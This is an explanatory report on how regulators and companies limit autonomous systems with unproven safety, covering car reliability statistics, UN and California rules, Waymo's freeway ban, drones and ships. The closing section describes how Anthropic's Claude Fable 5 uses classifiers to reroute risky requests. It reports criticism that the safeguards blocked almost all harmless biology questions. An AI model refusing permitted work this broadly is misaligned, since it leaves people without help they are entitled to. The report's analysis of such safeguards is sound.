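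The manufacturer proposes a master list for each aircraft type and the aviation authority approves it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. In the American system, airlines have 3, 10 or 120 days to repair most listed items, depending on the item's category, and the rest have individual limits.

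The same multiplication shows why repair deadlines matter. Suppose an aircraft flies ten hours a day with one of two units broken, and the other unit fails on average once every 100,000 hours. The chance that the second unit will fail before the first is repaired is 0.03 percent with a 3-day deadline, 0.1 percent with a 10-day deadline and 1.2 percent with a 120-day deadline. Long deadlines are suitable only for equipment whose complete loss would be a minor problem.

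HORIBA MIRA applies this idea in its proposal for a minimum equipment list for each mode of an automated vehicle. This should work well for sensors and brakes. It works less well for a weakness in perception, because a company whose cars fail to detect some closed lanes may not know how often this happens or when a fix will be ready.

### Using what is known before the test

The RAND calculation uses no prior knowledge about the car. Its 95 percent confidence level means that a car above the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, not that a car that passes is 95 percent likely to be safe. A regulator usually wants to know how likely the car is to be safe, and estimating that requires a judgment about the car before the test begins.

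Bayesian inference combines an assessor's opinion about the failure rate, called a prior, with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements about the failure rate. The reported result is the least favourable that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

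Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to RAND's problem. Their assessor is confident to a degree *θ* that the car is at least 100 times safer than the average human driver. If it isn't, the worst case is a car barely more dangerous than a human, because a much more dangerous one would probably have killed someone during the test. To be 95 percent sure that the car is as safe as a human, the company needs

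clean miles = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) ÷ (human fatality rate − target fatality rate)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5.

| Confidence before the test | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Strong evidence from elsewhere can reduce the required driving to about a quarter of what RAND calculated, but a sceptical assessor needs more than RAND calculated. For an assessor who is already 95 percent confident, the formula gives zero, because that is the confidence required. A company therefore has a lot to gain from an inflated prior.

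Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simulation, on verification of the car's simpler safety systems, and on how often similar systems turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give two examples of systems that fell short despite expensive development and checking: the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

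Restricted vehicles can have far easier targets. For example, a farm vehicle in a closed field might be allowed one failure per 1,000 miles. If assessors start out 90 percent confident that its true rate is one in 10,000 miles or better, the conservative method requires about 830 miles without a failure, compared with 3,000 for RAND's method, and a single vehicle could cover either distance.

### Confidence bootstrapping

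Companies often start with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping and work out how much confidence it justifies. They calculate the chance of completing the next stretch of operation without a mishap, rather than trying to establish a failure rate for the vehicle's lifetime. The assessor decides what counts as a mishap, such as a death or any crash.

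Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a vehicle has no design fault that could cause a mishap, and has no idea how serious a fault would be if there were one. Imagine 1,000 vehicle designs for which that judgement is right on average, so 900 have no fault and 100 do. The most troublesome faults are the moderately rare ones. A fault that strikes every few miles would already have come to light, and one that strikes once in a billion miles probably won't matter in the next stretch. In the worst case, each faulty design has a 48.7 percent chance of getting through *n* miles:

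| | Designs without a fault | Faulty designs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No mishap after *n* miles | 900 | 48.7 | 948.7 |
| No mishap after another *n* miles | 900 | 23.7 | 923.7 |

Of the 948.7 designs that get through the first stretch, 923.7 also get through the second. So after *n* clean miles, the assessor can be about 97.4 percent confident that the next *n* will also be clean.

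To find the worst case, let *s* be the chance that a faulty design gets through *n* miles. Then

confidence in the next *n* miles = (0.9 + 0.1s²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1s)

This is lowest when s² + 18s − 9 = 0, which gives *s* = 0.487 and a confidence of 97.37 percent. A mixture of different faults can't give a lower figure, because the result would be a weighted average of the figures for each fault. For a stretch of another length *m*, the power of 2 becomes 1 + m/n. With the same 90 percent prior, the worst cases are:

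| Next stretch | Confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of *n* | 99.6% |
| *n* | 97.4% |
| 5 times *n* | 94.0% |
| 10 times *n* | 92.7% |
| Without limit | 90% |

The confidence never falls below 90 percent, because a design without a fault never causes a mishap. The further ahead the assessor looks, the more the result depends on the prior rather than the driving. An assessor who starts only 50 percent confident that the design has no fault can still be 95 percent confident, but only for the next fifth of *n*.

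Fleet growth shortens the time this confidence covers. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. With a 92 percent prior, those 120 vehicle-months support 95 percent confidence in another 600 without one. Five vehicles would take ten years to accumulate 600 vehicle-months, but if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches that total in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the covered period from falling below about 15 months. A regulator could use this calculation to limit how fast a fleet grows.

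The result depends on several assumptions:

- The 90 percent prior is justified.
- The vehicle doesn't change, or changes only for the better.
- The next stretch has the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the last.
- Mishaps on different trips are independent, once the failure rate is fixed.
- Somebody would have noticed a mishap.

Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions can hold for an automated truck in a mine or a driverless metro train, where the task is well understood and engineers avoid changing safety-critical software. But a robotaxi's software changes often, and driving in summer is poor evidence of safety in winter. A large learned driving system is also unlikely to be free of faults. A simple safety monitor might be, much as Littlewood and Rushby assumed a simple backup might be, but it can't catch every danger in city traffic.

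For an ordinary self-driving car, the method replaces "no fault" with a very low failure rate. If an assessor is 80 percent sure that a car has at most one accident in 100 million km, the method can treat it as nearly faultless for the first million km, when such a car would have only about a 1 percent chance of an accident. Beyond that distance, the approximation becomes less accurate. Even a good car will eventually have an accident, and the basic method can't account for one, because a single accident reduces the confidence that there is no fault to zero.

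### Moving evidence to a new city or version

A car with a good record in one city may need more testing in another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, just enough to pass their test with a 90 percent prior. If the assessor were certain that city B is no more dangerous, the car would need no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death in city B, and at 80 percent confidence it needs about 170 million. The same numbers apply to a new software version that is probably no worse than the old one.

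City B needs more than twice as many miles as city A did because the assessor began with a 90 percent belief that the car would meet a very demanding target in city A, but has only an 80 percent belief that city B compares well with A. The assessor should also use any independent evidence about the car's safety in city B.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that stays in one city while the season changes. In their example, 14 percent of driving scenarios are adverse in autumn and winter, but only 9 percent in spring and summer. They take this as grounds for 90 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe in summer. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. If the car also has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence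 from 84.4 to 89.9 percent that it fails less than once in 1,000 summer scenarios.

The second figure looks too high for a worst case. The paper leaves out its proof, and these beliefs satisfy all its stated conditions:

| Belief | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
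| 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 |

After the same clean record, they give a confidence of only 84.7 percent. The last belief is absurd, but the conditions allow it, so the worst case has to include it. The broader finding still holds that winter driving provides some evidence about safety in summer, but much less per scenario than summer driving does.

Both methods need a number for how likely the new conditions are to be no worse than the old ones, and their results depend heavily on it. An assessor would have trouble defending even 50 percent for a change from summer to winter, or from city streets to freeways. In the city example, a confidence of 10 percent or less makes the worst-case result zero no matter how far the car drives.

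### What a clean record can hide

Tests are often less independent than the statistical calculation requires. A shuttle that repeats one quiet route in good weather can build up a very long failure-free record that provides no evidence about how it performs in rain. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that once an assessor allows for such repetition, more failure-free testing can eventually lower confidence, because an extremely long clean run starts to look more like a sign of repetitive tests than of a reliable system.

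The reversal doesn't happen if the system may have no faults, because the absence of faults would also explain a failure-free run of any length. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70 percent sure is faultless. This is another reason to keep the monitor and recovery function simple enough to be plausibly faultless. For complex driving software, varied tests are probably worth more than extra miles on the same route.

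Records of failures can be incomplete too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor whose log shows that an error occurred but not whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. If there have been no errors, the missing detail makes no difference.

After a monitor makes one error, the evidence needed to restore confidence in it can depend greatly on whether the assessor considers the type of error. In one example, the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who ignores the type of error would want about 10 billion more correct decisions before returning to 95 percent confidence. One who takes it into account would want about 10 trillion. Under weaker assumptions about the monitor, no number of correct decisions would be enough.

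An assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor almost never makes one particular type of error. If the monitor being assessed makes that error, it is probably not a good one, and restoring trust in it may take a thousand times more evidence. Counting all errors together hides this. When the type of error is unknown, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the result for every possible type and using the lowest.

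These are worst cases with extremely strict targets, so the factor of 1,000 won't carry over to every monitor. But recording the type of error takes little effort compared with driving the extra miles. It is harder to tell after a step-down whether it was necessary, because the step-down may have prevented the accident that would have shown it was. The company then has to use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened, and the reconstruction can be wrong.

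### Who bears the risk?

Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping on public roads, which means using early mishap-free testing to justify more testing. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that this exposes other road users to undue risk. He extends the criticism to phased releases and to arguments that a system is "probably perfect". The outline of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), states that safety testing without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix it.

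This objection is strong because the 97.4 percent applies only after the first *n* miles. During those miles, the only assurance of safety is the prior. If the faults are gross, nearly all of the 100 faulty designs among the imaginary 1,000 will cause a mishap in that first stretch, so the chance of a mishap could be close to 10 percent. Starting small also doesn't lower the chance that a fault will eventually hurt someone, unless the company finds the fault by other means.

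Starting with a small fleet limits how many people get hurt before the company reacts. Suppose a fault causes a crash once in a million miles and the company needs two weeks after the first crash to find the fault. In that time, a fleet driving 1,000 miles a day would have about a 1 percent chance of another crash, while a fleet driving a million miles a day would have about 14 more crashes. This is the best argument for a slow rollout, but it works only if the company stops or restricts the fleet after the first crash instead of dismissing the crash as bad luck.

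Supporters of early deployment can answer that people also die while deployment is delayed, and Waymo's record makes this a serious argument for city streets. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman considers a reduction in total harm only a starting point. The total doesn't show whether a company has moved risk onto particular people, such as road workers. It is also known only afterwards, so at the start of a rollout the benefit of saving lives is as uncertain as the risk.

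Koopman would base bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on mileage. The company could predict things that happen much more often than crashes, such as how many closed lanes its cars will overlook per 1,000 encountered, and check the predictions with trained safety drivers on board. If the cars overlook more than predicted, the safety argument has failed before anyone is hurt, and the company shouldn't expand the fleet until it knows why. Such checks can find only problems that somebody thought to predict, so a fleet still needs the slow growth that Bishop and colleagues calculate.

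The two approaches work together fairly well. Evidence from simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving should establish the prior, because the public bears little of the risk while a company gathers it. Driving without a safety driver can then add confidence in small steps, at low speeds and in places where an accident is unlikely to kill. A company that skips the earlier testing and relies on incident-free miles instead puts other road users at risk to find out whether its car has a fault.

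## How do regulators approve limited operation?

A regulator that doubts the evidence for a system doesn't have to refuse it outright. It can approve the system with limits. The main ones are:

| What the regulator limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Waymo's driverless cars may use California's city streets but not its freeways |
| Speed | UN Regulation 157 at first allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h |
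| Weather | A permit excludes driverless trips in snow |
| Task | A drone may inspect power lines but not carry parcels |
| Fleet size | In August 2023 California's DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night |
| Supervision | A car may use the freeway only with a trained specialist at the wheel |
| Duration | An airline has ten days to repair a broken part |

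Driving less, driving slowly and avoiding difficult situations reduce risk in different ways. A human supervisor may also catch the system's mistakes.

Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A regulator can check a fleet limit by counting cars, but even a geographic limit can fail when traffic is diverted. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for its new rules on heavy vehicles describes police sending a driverless truck off a closed freeway onto another route. That route may lie outside the truck's operational design domain (ODD), so the truck may need to seek a minimal risk condition (MRC) instead.

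### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, both have the same technical requirements but work through different treaties.

Global Technical Regulation 26 leaves each country to write the requirements into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it can't do so must notify the forum in writing and explain why. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval.

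Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months.

A manufacturer has to do roughly the following:

1. Set up a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes. Auditors check it.
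2. Define the ODD.
3. Test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
4. Submit a safety case for the system within that ODD.
5. Monitor the vehicles in service and report safety problems.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This suits limited operation, because a manufacturer can define a small operational design domain (ODD) and argue only that the system is safe within it. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who register vehicles and license drivers, told NHTSA that manufacturers could certify a limited ODD first and expand it as operating data supports broader claims.

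Under the UN rules, the manufacturer sets the first limits, and the authority judges whether the safety case supports them. The manufacturer has a reason to keep the ODD small, since a larger one takes more work to validate, but also a commercial reason to make it large.

### What happens when the system can't continue

The rules distinguish automated driving features that need a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over, from features that don't. A feature that needs a fallback user must check that the person is ready before handing over control. The draft that NHTSA published for comment required the person to be awake and correctly seated. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition (MRC).

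A feature without a fallback user has to stop the vehicle without human help. Draft guidance suggested that such features could meet a lower standard. SAE objected in April 2026 and proposed that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). SAE's version makes more sense, because a robotaxi with nobody in the front seat needs a good stopping place at least as much as a car with a driver.

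The rules specify when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs says the vehicle should normally end up fully stopped with the parking brake on. Because the rules leave the location open, the manufacturer has to justify in its safety case whether the vehicle stops in the lane or on the shoulder. This avoids forcing a damaged car to attempt a lane change, but it also allows the problem Smith identified, in which a badly designed car reaches the condition by stopping wherever it can.

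The draft was stricter about collisions. It required the vehicle to stay put after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry trade group. Such a rule would have forbidden the Cruise car's second movement in 2023. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in much of the United States. That concern is reasonable on a dark freeway, but a rule could also let a remote operator release the car after checking that nobody is underneath it.

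### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

UN experts have argued over the name of this condition for years. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020), an earlier drafting group chose "minimal risk manoeuvre" over "minimum risk manoeuvre" in 2020 because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available, whereas "minimum" would have suggested that no lower risk was possible. The 2026 rules later replaced "minimal" too, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a late amendment that removed a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" from a table.

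The term "mitigated" was probably chosen because even "minimal" overstated how safe the vehicle would be. A car that loses its sensors and stops in a live lane has reduced the risk of driving blind, but the remaining risk may still be large. "Mitigated" describes such a stop more accurately. It is also a lower standard, so the safety case has to explain how much risk remains and why that is acceptable.

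### Who can judge a safety case?

The draft's general standard was that the system should perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance complains that this can't be measured. Nobody has figures for how often a careful driver enters a closed lane, for example, so two authorities could disagree about whether the same car meets the standard.

The Alliance also opposes government review of each safety case before deployment. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls. The Alliance argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity for such deep reviews. It would accept an independent reviewer but wants to allow that reviewer to come from inside the company. AAMVA, by contrast, wants approval in advance, review by a third party and published summaries of the safety case.

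The Alliance is probably right about capacity, and the approval system makes the problem worse. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether a requirement on authorities' competence applied to countries that receive an approval as well as those that grant one. The United Kingdom replied that it applied only to those that grant one. If one authority does a poor review, other countries may therefore admit the car without the expertise to notice. This supports training the authorities' reviewers more than doing without them, because a company's own reviewers may find it hard to delay a launch, even if they are excellent engineers.

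Another dispute is about how much review is needed when the ODD expands. The Alliance doesn't want full recertification for incremental adjustments. That seems fair when a company adds a neighbourhood much like the ones it already serves. A move from city streets to freeways isn't incremental, because speeds are higher, work zones are different and stopping is more dangerous. An authority could require a new review whenever a change adds a kind of situation the old safety case didn't cover, or makes the fallback less safe.

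In-service reporting is meant to catch problems that the first review missed. The draft thresholds included injuries that needed medical attention and vehicles that needed towing. The Alliance points out that these could cover an injury for which someone bought a bandage, or a car immobilised by a broken sensor. They could also miss serious events, such as a car driving into a work zone without hitting anyone. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs covers such cases better, because it treats a performance limitation within the declared ODD as reportable if it creates an unreasonable risk.

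These rules will change. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Waymo's year on California's freeways

California requires a DMV permit to operate self-driving vehicles on public roads, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Under rules the DMV proposed in 2025, an ordinary car would need at least 50,000 test miles before moving to the next permit stage, and a heavy truck 500,000. Meeting these minimums proves little on its own. Driving 50,000 miles without a serious failure can't rule out a rate of 60 such failures per million miles, so the decision still depends mostly on the DMV's judgement of the other evidence.

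Waymo had reached the last stage, and its freeway service then went like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens driverless freeway rides to some passengers |
| May 2026 | It pauses them after cars enter work zones |
| June 2026 | It files a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions |
| Later in 2026 | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
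| 6 November | A car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public |

Potter reports that in the second incident, an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. Police use such "traffic breaks" to clear the road ahead, for instance so a crew can remove debris. A car that gets past the police may be heading for whatever they are protecting.

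The order applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company can't make driverless freeway trips even as tests. It can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo stopped freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, and also in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Waymo therefore made its own decision to pause in those three cities and may be able to resume there without showing the DMV anything.

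### Isolated incidents or a pattern?

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It has also cited the crash record described in the previous section. The DMV described "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrective measures had not fixed.

The DMV's argument about the pattern is stronger. If each car independently missed one closure in 1,000, the chance that three given cars would all miss the same closure would be one in a billion. It is much more likely that the three shared a weakness and that something about this closure, such as how the crew had placed the cones, exposed it. Every car in the fleet runs similar software, so any of them might have missed it too.

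Waymo's safety figures count crashes, so they don't measure this risk. Its cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be a hazard to road workers, who are a tiny share of the people they pass. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety, because there have been so few incursions. If one incursion in 50 led to somebody being hit, there would still be about a three in four chance of seeing 15 without an injury.

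The figures do support leaving the cars on city streets. The DMV could have suspended the whole permit, as it did with Cruise, but passengers would then have lost a service that appears to prevent crashes. Restricting the cars to city streets kept most of that benefit.

The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before it lets them back on freeways. Waymo says it is working with the department to resume freeway driving. The DMV will review any corrective steps the company submits, but has given no timetable.

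### China's speed and road limits

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set much narrower limits in its first conditional permits for Level 3 cars, issued in December 2025. One car, a Changan Deepal, could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on named expressways in Chongqing. The other, a BAIC Arcfox, could do so at up to 80 km/h on named expressways in Beijing. Each had to stay in a single lane, and only designated fleet operators could use the system.

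Together, the limits in the Deepal permit make a very simple fallback acceptable, which is to stop in the lane. In a traffic jam, the cars behind are also moving slowly, so they are less likely to hit the stopped car hard. The Arcfox needs stronger evidence for the same fallback, because a car at 80 km/h has about two and a half times as much kinetic energy as at 50 km/h, and the traffic around it may be moving faster too.

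China has since written a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its rules on stopping are more specific than the UN's. If the fallback user doesn't respond, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes and aim for the roadside, where it won't obstruct traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An authority can check these requirements more easily than a general duty to reduce risk, but the car needs sensors good enough for the lane change.

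### Drones and the people below them

European drone rules tie the limit to the evidence more explicitly. EU Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no advance authorisation, while the riskiest need certification much like that of a crewed aircraft. The "specific" category covers flights in between, for which an operator assesses the risk of a particular operation and a national aviation authority decides whether to authorise it.

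The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which considers how large and fast the drone is, how many people live below its route and what other aircraft it might meet. The more dangerous the operation, the more reliable the drone and its operator have to be. In simplified form,

deaths per flight hour = control losses per hour × people per km² × area struck in km²

Suppose the authority accepts one death in a million flight hours, and a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 20 m². With the rule of three from the previous section, the requirements would be:

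| People per km² | Acceptable losses of control | Flight hours without one to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |

SORA uses classes instead of this formula, but it moves in similar tenfold steps. An operator can therefore start over farmland with modest evidence and estimate beforehand what it will need to fly over a town. Operators can also rely on design standards, procedures and training, and can earn credit for a parachute that makes a falling drone less deadly.

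SORA also requires evidence that the drone will stay inside its permitted area, and more evidence if the neighbouring area is crowded. Restricting a drone to farmland does little to protect people if it can lose navigation and drift over a nearby football stadium.

The method suits drones because a loss of control is usually obvious and the number of people below is roughly known. A robotaxi is among people nearly all the time, and its worst mistakes may go unnoticed unless somebody checks. Still, a road regulator could also publish the evidence required for each step before a company asks to take it.

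### A voluntary code for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is moving more slowly. Under a timetable agreed in 2025, it was due to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Governments would then gather experience with the code before a mandatory one took effect in January 2032.

The draft code uses an "operational envelope", which is much like an ODD, and requires planned fallback states for when a ship can't stay inside it. The right fallback depends heavily on where the ship is. A ship might hold its position in open water or anchor near a harbour, but one that cuts its engines in a narrow channel can drift onto rocks. The country that registers the ship, known as its flag state, approves the arrangement.

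If regulators start with a voluntary code, careless operators can ignore it. But few large autonomous ships exist, so detailed binding rules written now would be based on very little experience.

### Who may lift the limits?

The regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | What is limited | Evidence | Who may lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The ODD that the manufacturer declares | Audit, safety case, tests and reports from service | The authority that granted the approval |
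| California's order to Waymo | Driverless operation on freeways | Proof that the cars can handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards | The DMV |
| Waymo's pause in other states | Freeway rides | Whatever the company considers sufficient | Waymo |
| China's first Level 3 permits | Speed, roads, traffic and operators | Tests and a government safety assessment | The ministry |
| EU "specific" drone flights | Place, type of flight and conditions | Risk assessment, with more evidence for riskier flights | The national aviation authority |
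| IMO's voluntary code | The ship's operational envelope | Risk assessment and tests | The flag state |

In practice, regulators lift most restrictions through a mixture of stated criteria and negotiation. Airlines' minimum equipment lists rely most on stated criteria, so a restriction ends when a mechanic has repaired the part and signed for it. The drone rules come fairly close to this. Regulation 157 relies more on negotiation, because governments raised its speed limit by agreeing on an amendment.

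California's order falls in between. Waymo knows which abilities it has to demonstrate but not how well its cars must perform, because the order sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". The company will presumably propose a test and present results, and the DMV will accept them or ask for more. This vagueness lets the DMV respond to problems it didn't foresee and lets Waymo argue for a test that its cars will pass.

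The public gains less, because if the freeways reopen, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the cars improved or the department gave way. The first pause is reason for caution, since Waymo imposed and ended it on its own, and its cars were in a closure again before the end of the year.

### What a good lifting criterion contains

A useful criterion starts with a failure that people can count, such as a driverless Waymo car crossing the cones or barriers of an active closure. Test drives with a specialist can supply the evidence, provided the company also counts each time the car would have entered the closure if the specialist hadn't intervened.

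The next step is to set a threshold, which has to reflect the size of the fleet. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 200 freeway closures a night. A miss rate of one in 1,000 would mean an incursion every five nights, or 73 a year. Reducing that to about one a year would require a miss rate of no more than one in 73,000, and showing this directly would take about 219,000 encounters without a miss.

That is probably too many to collect in testing, so the company would need a second safeguard. It could use the highway department's list of planned closures to route cars around them. If the list covered 99 percent of closures, the cars would have to recognise only two a night by themselves. With the same miss rate of one in 1,000, they would enter a closed road about once every 500 nights. Showing that miss rate takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which a test fleet might collect in a month or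 two.

This works only if unlisted closures are no harder to recognise than listed ones. They may well be harder, because a crew that closes a lane in a hurry may also set out fewer cones. The criterion should therefore require tests on a variety of unplanned closures, since repeated drives past the same closures add little evidence.

Traffic breaks are too rare to test this way. The highway patrol could instead stage them on a closed road, with different vehicles, light patterns and weather. A car that passed every work-zone test could still mishandle a traffic break, so the DMV should state a separate requirement for each ability. It should also keep the right to refuse approval if testing reveals a new danger, but have to give its reasons in writing.

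Someone other than the company should also check the evidence. The DMV could pick some nights at random and compare the cars' recordings with the highway department's closure records, without needing to repeat every test. A summary could be public without revealing how the software works.

Fixed criteria do have drawbacks. Engineers may tune the cars to the test, and a threshold chosen with little data may be too strict or too lenient. These are good reasons to lift the restriction in stages. The DMV might first allow a small number of driverless cars on freeways by day, when there are fewer closures, and then extend the hours and the fleet. It should decide beforehand when it would reverse each step. For example, after one incursion it could restrict every car to city streets until the company had explained the incident, and after two in a year it could end driverless freeway service until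 a new review.

The criterion must also specify what happens if nobody acts. California's order stays in force until the DMV lifts it, so delay costs Waymo money but doesn't put road workers at risk. If the order expired after 90 days instead, a short-staffed agency could reopen the freeways by missing a deadline, putting road workers at risk. It would be fairer to keep the restriction open-ended and give the DMV a deadline, such as 60 days, to answer a complete application.

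## How do AI companies restrict models they cannot yet fully safeguard?

In 2026 AI companies began to release language models that fall back to weaker ones. The companies have mostly decided for themselves how to restrict their models, whereas regulators decide where a driverless car may operate. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic considered the model good enough at hacking and biological research to help people cause serious harm, so requests on risky subjects go to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Fable answers most other requests itself.

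Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations under the name Claude Mythos 5.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the process in the company's apps:

1. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to spot risky subjects, check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations.
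2. If no classifier flags anything, Fable answers.
3. If one does, the app runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation.
4. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

A user can trigger a switch without typing anything risky, for instance by asking for a summary of a web page that mentions malware. Switching back may not help, because the flagged material is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Similarly, a car that returns to full speed with a faulty lidar may have to slow down again because the fault is still there.

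Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they choose what to do. Developers who build software on Fable get a refusal by default and have to set up any fallback themselves.

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal. Car designers give a similar reason for letting a car keep driving slowly when it doesn't have to stop.

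### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions

For earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. By June it was no longer certain this was enough. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the new model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for previous models.

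Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about symptoms and lab results, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that useful and dangerous biology can look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A weapons programme could pass off its work as ordinary research.

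This restriction resembles the California DMV's order on freeways. Software can identify biology questions fairly reliably, but it can identify the ones that are dangerous to answer much less reliably. Anthropic restricted biology questions as a group until it could restrict only the dangerous ones.

The rerouting of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers, which pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

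In August, Anthropic narrowed its restriction on biology questions. Its staff rewrote the rules for which questions the classifier should let through, asked experts to comment, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent.

That figure shows how much less often the classifier interrupts people, but not how often it misses a dangerous request. A classifier that flagged nothing would cut fallbacks by 100 percent. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate. (Dual-use work can serve both good and harmful ends.)

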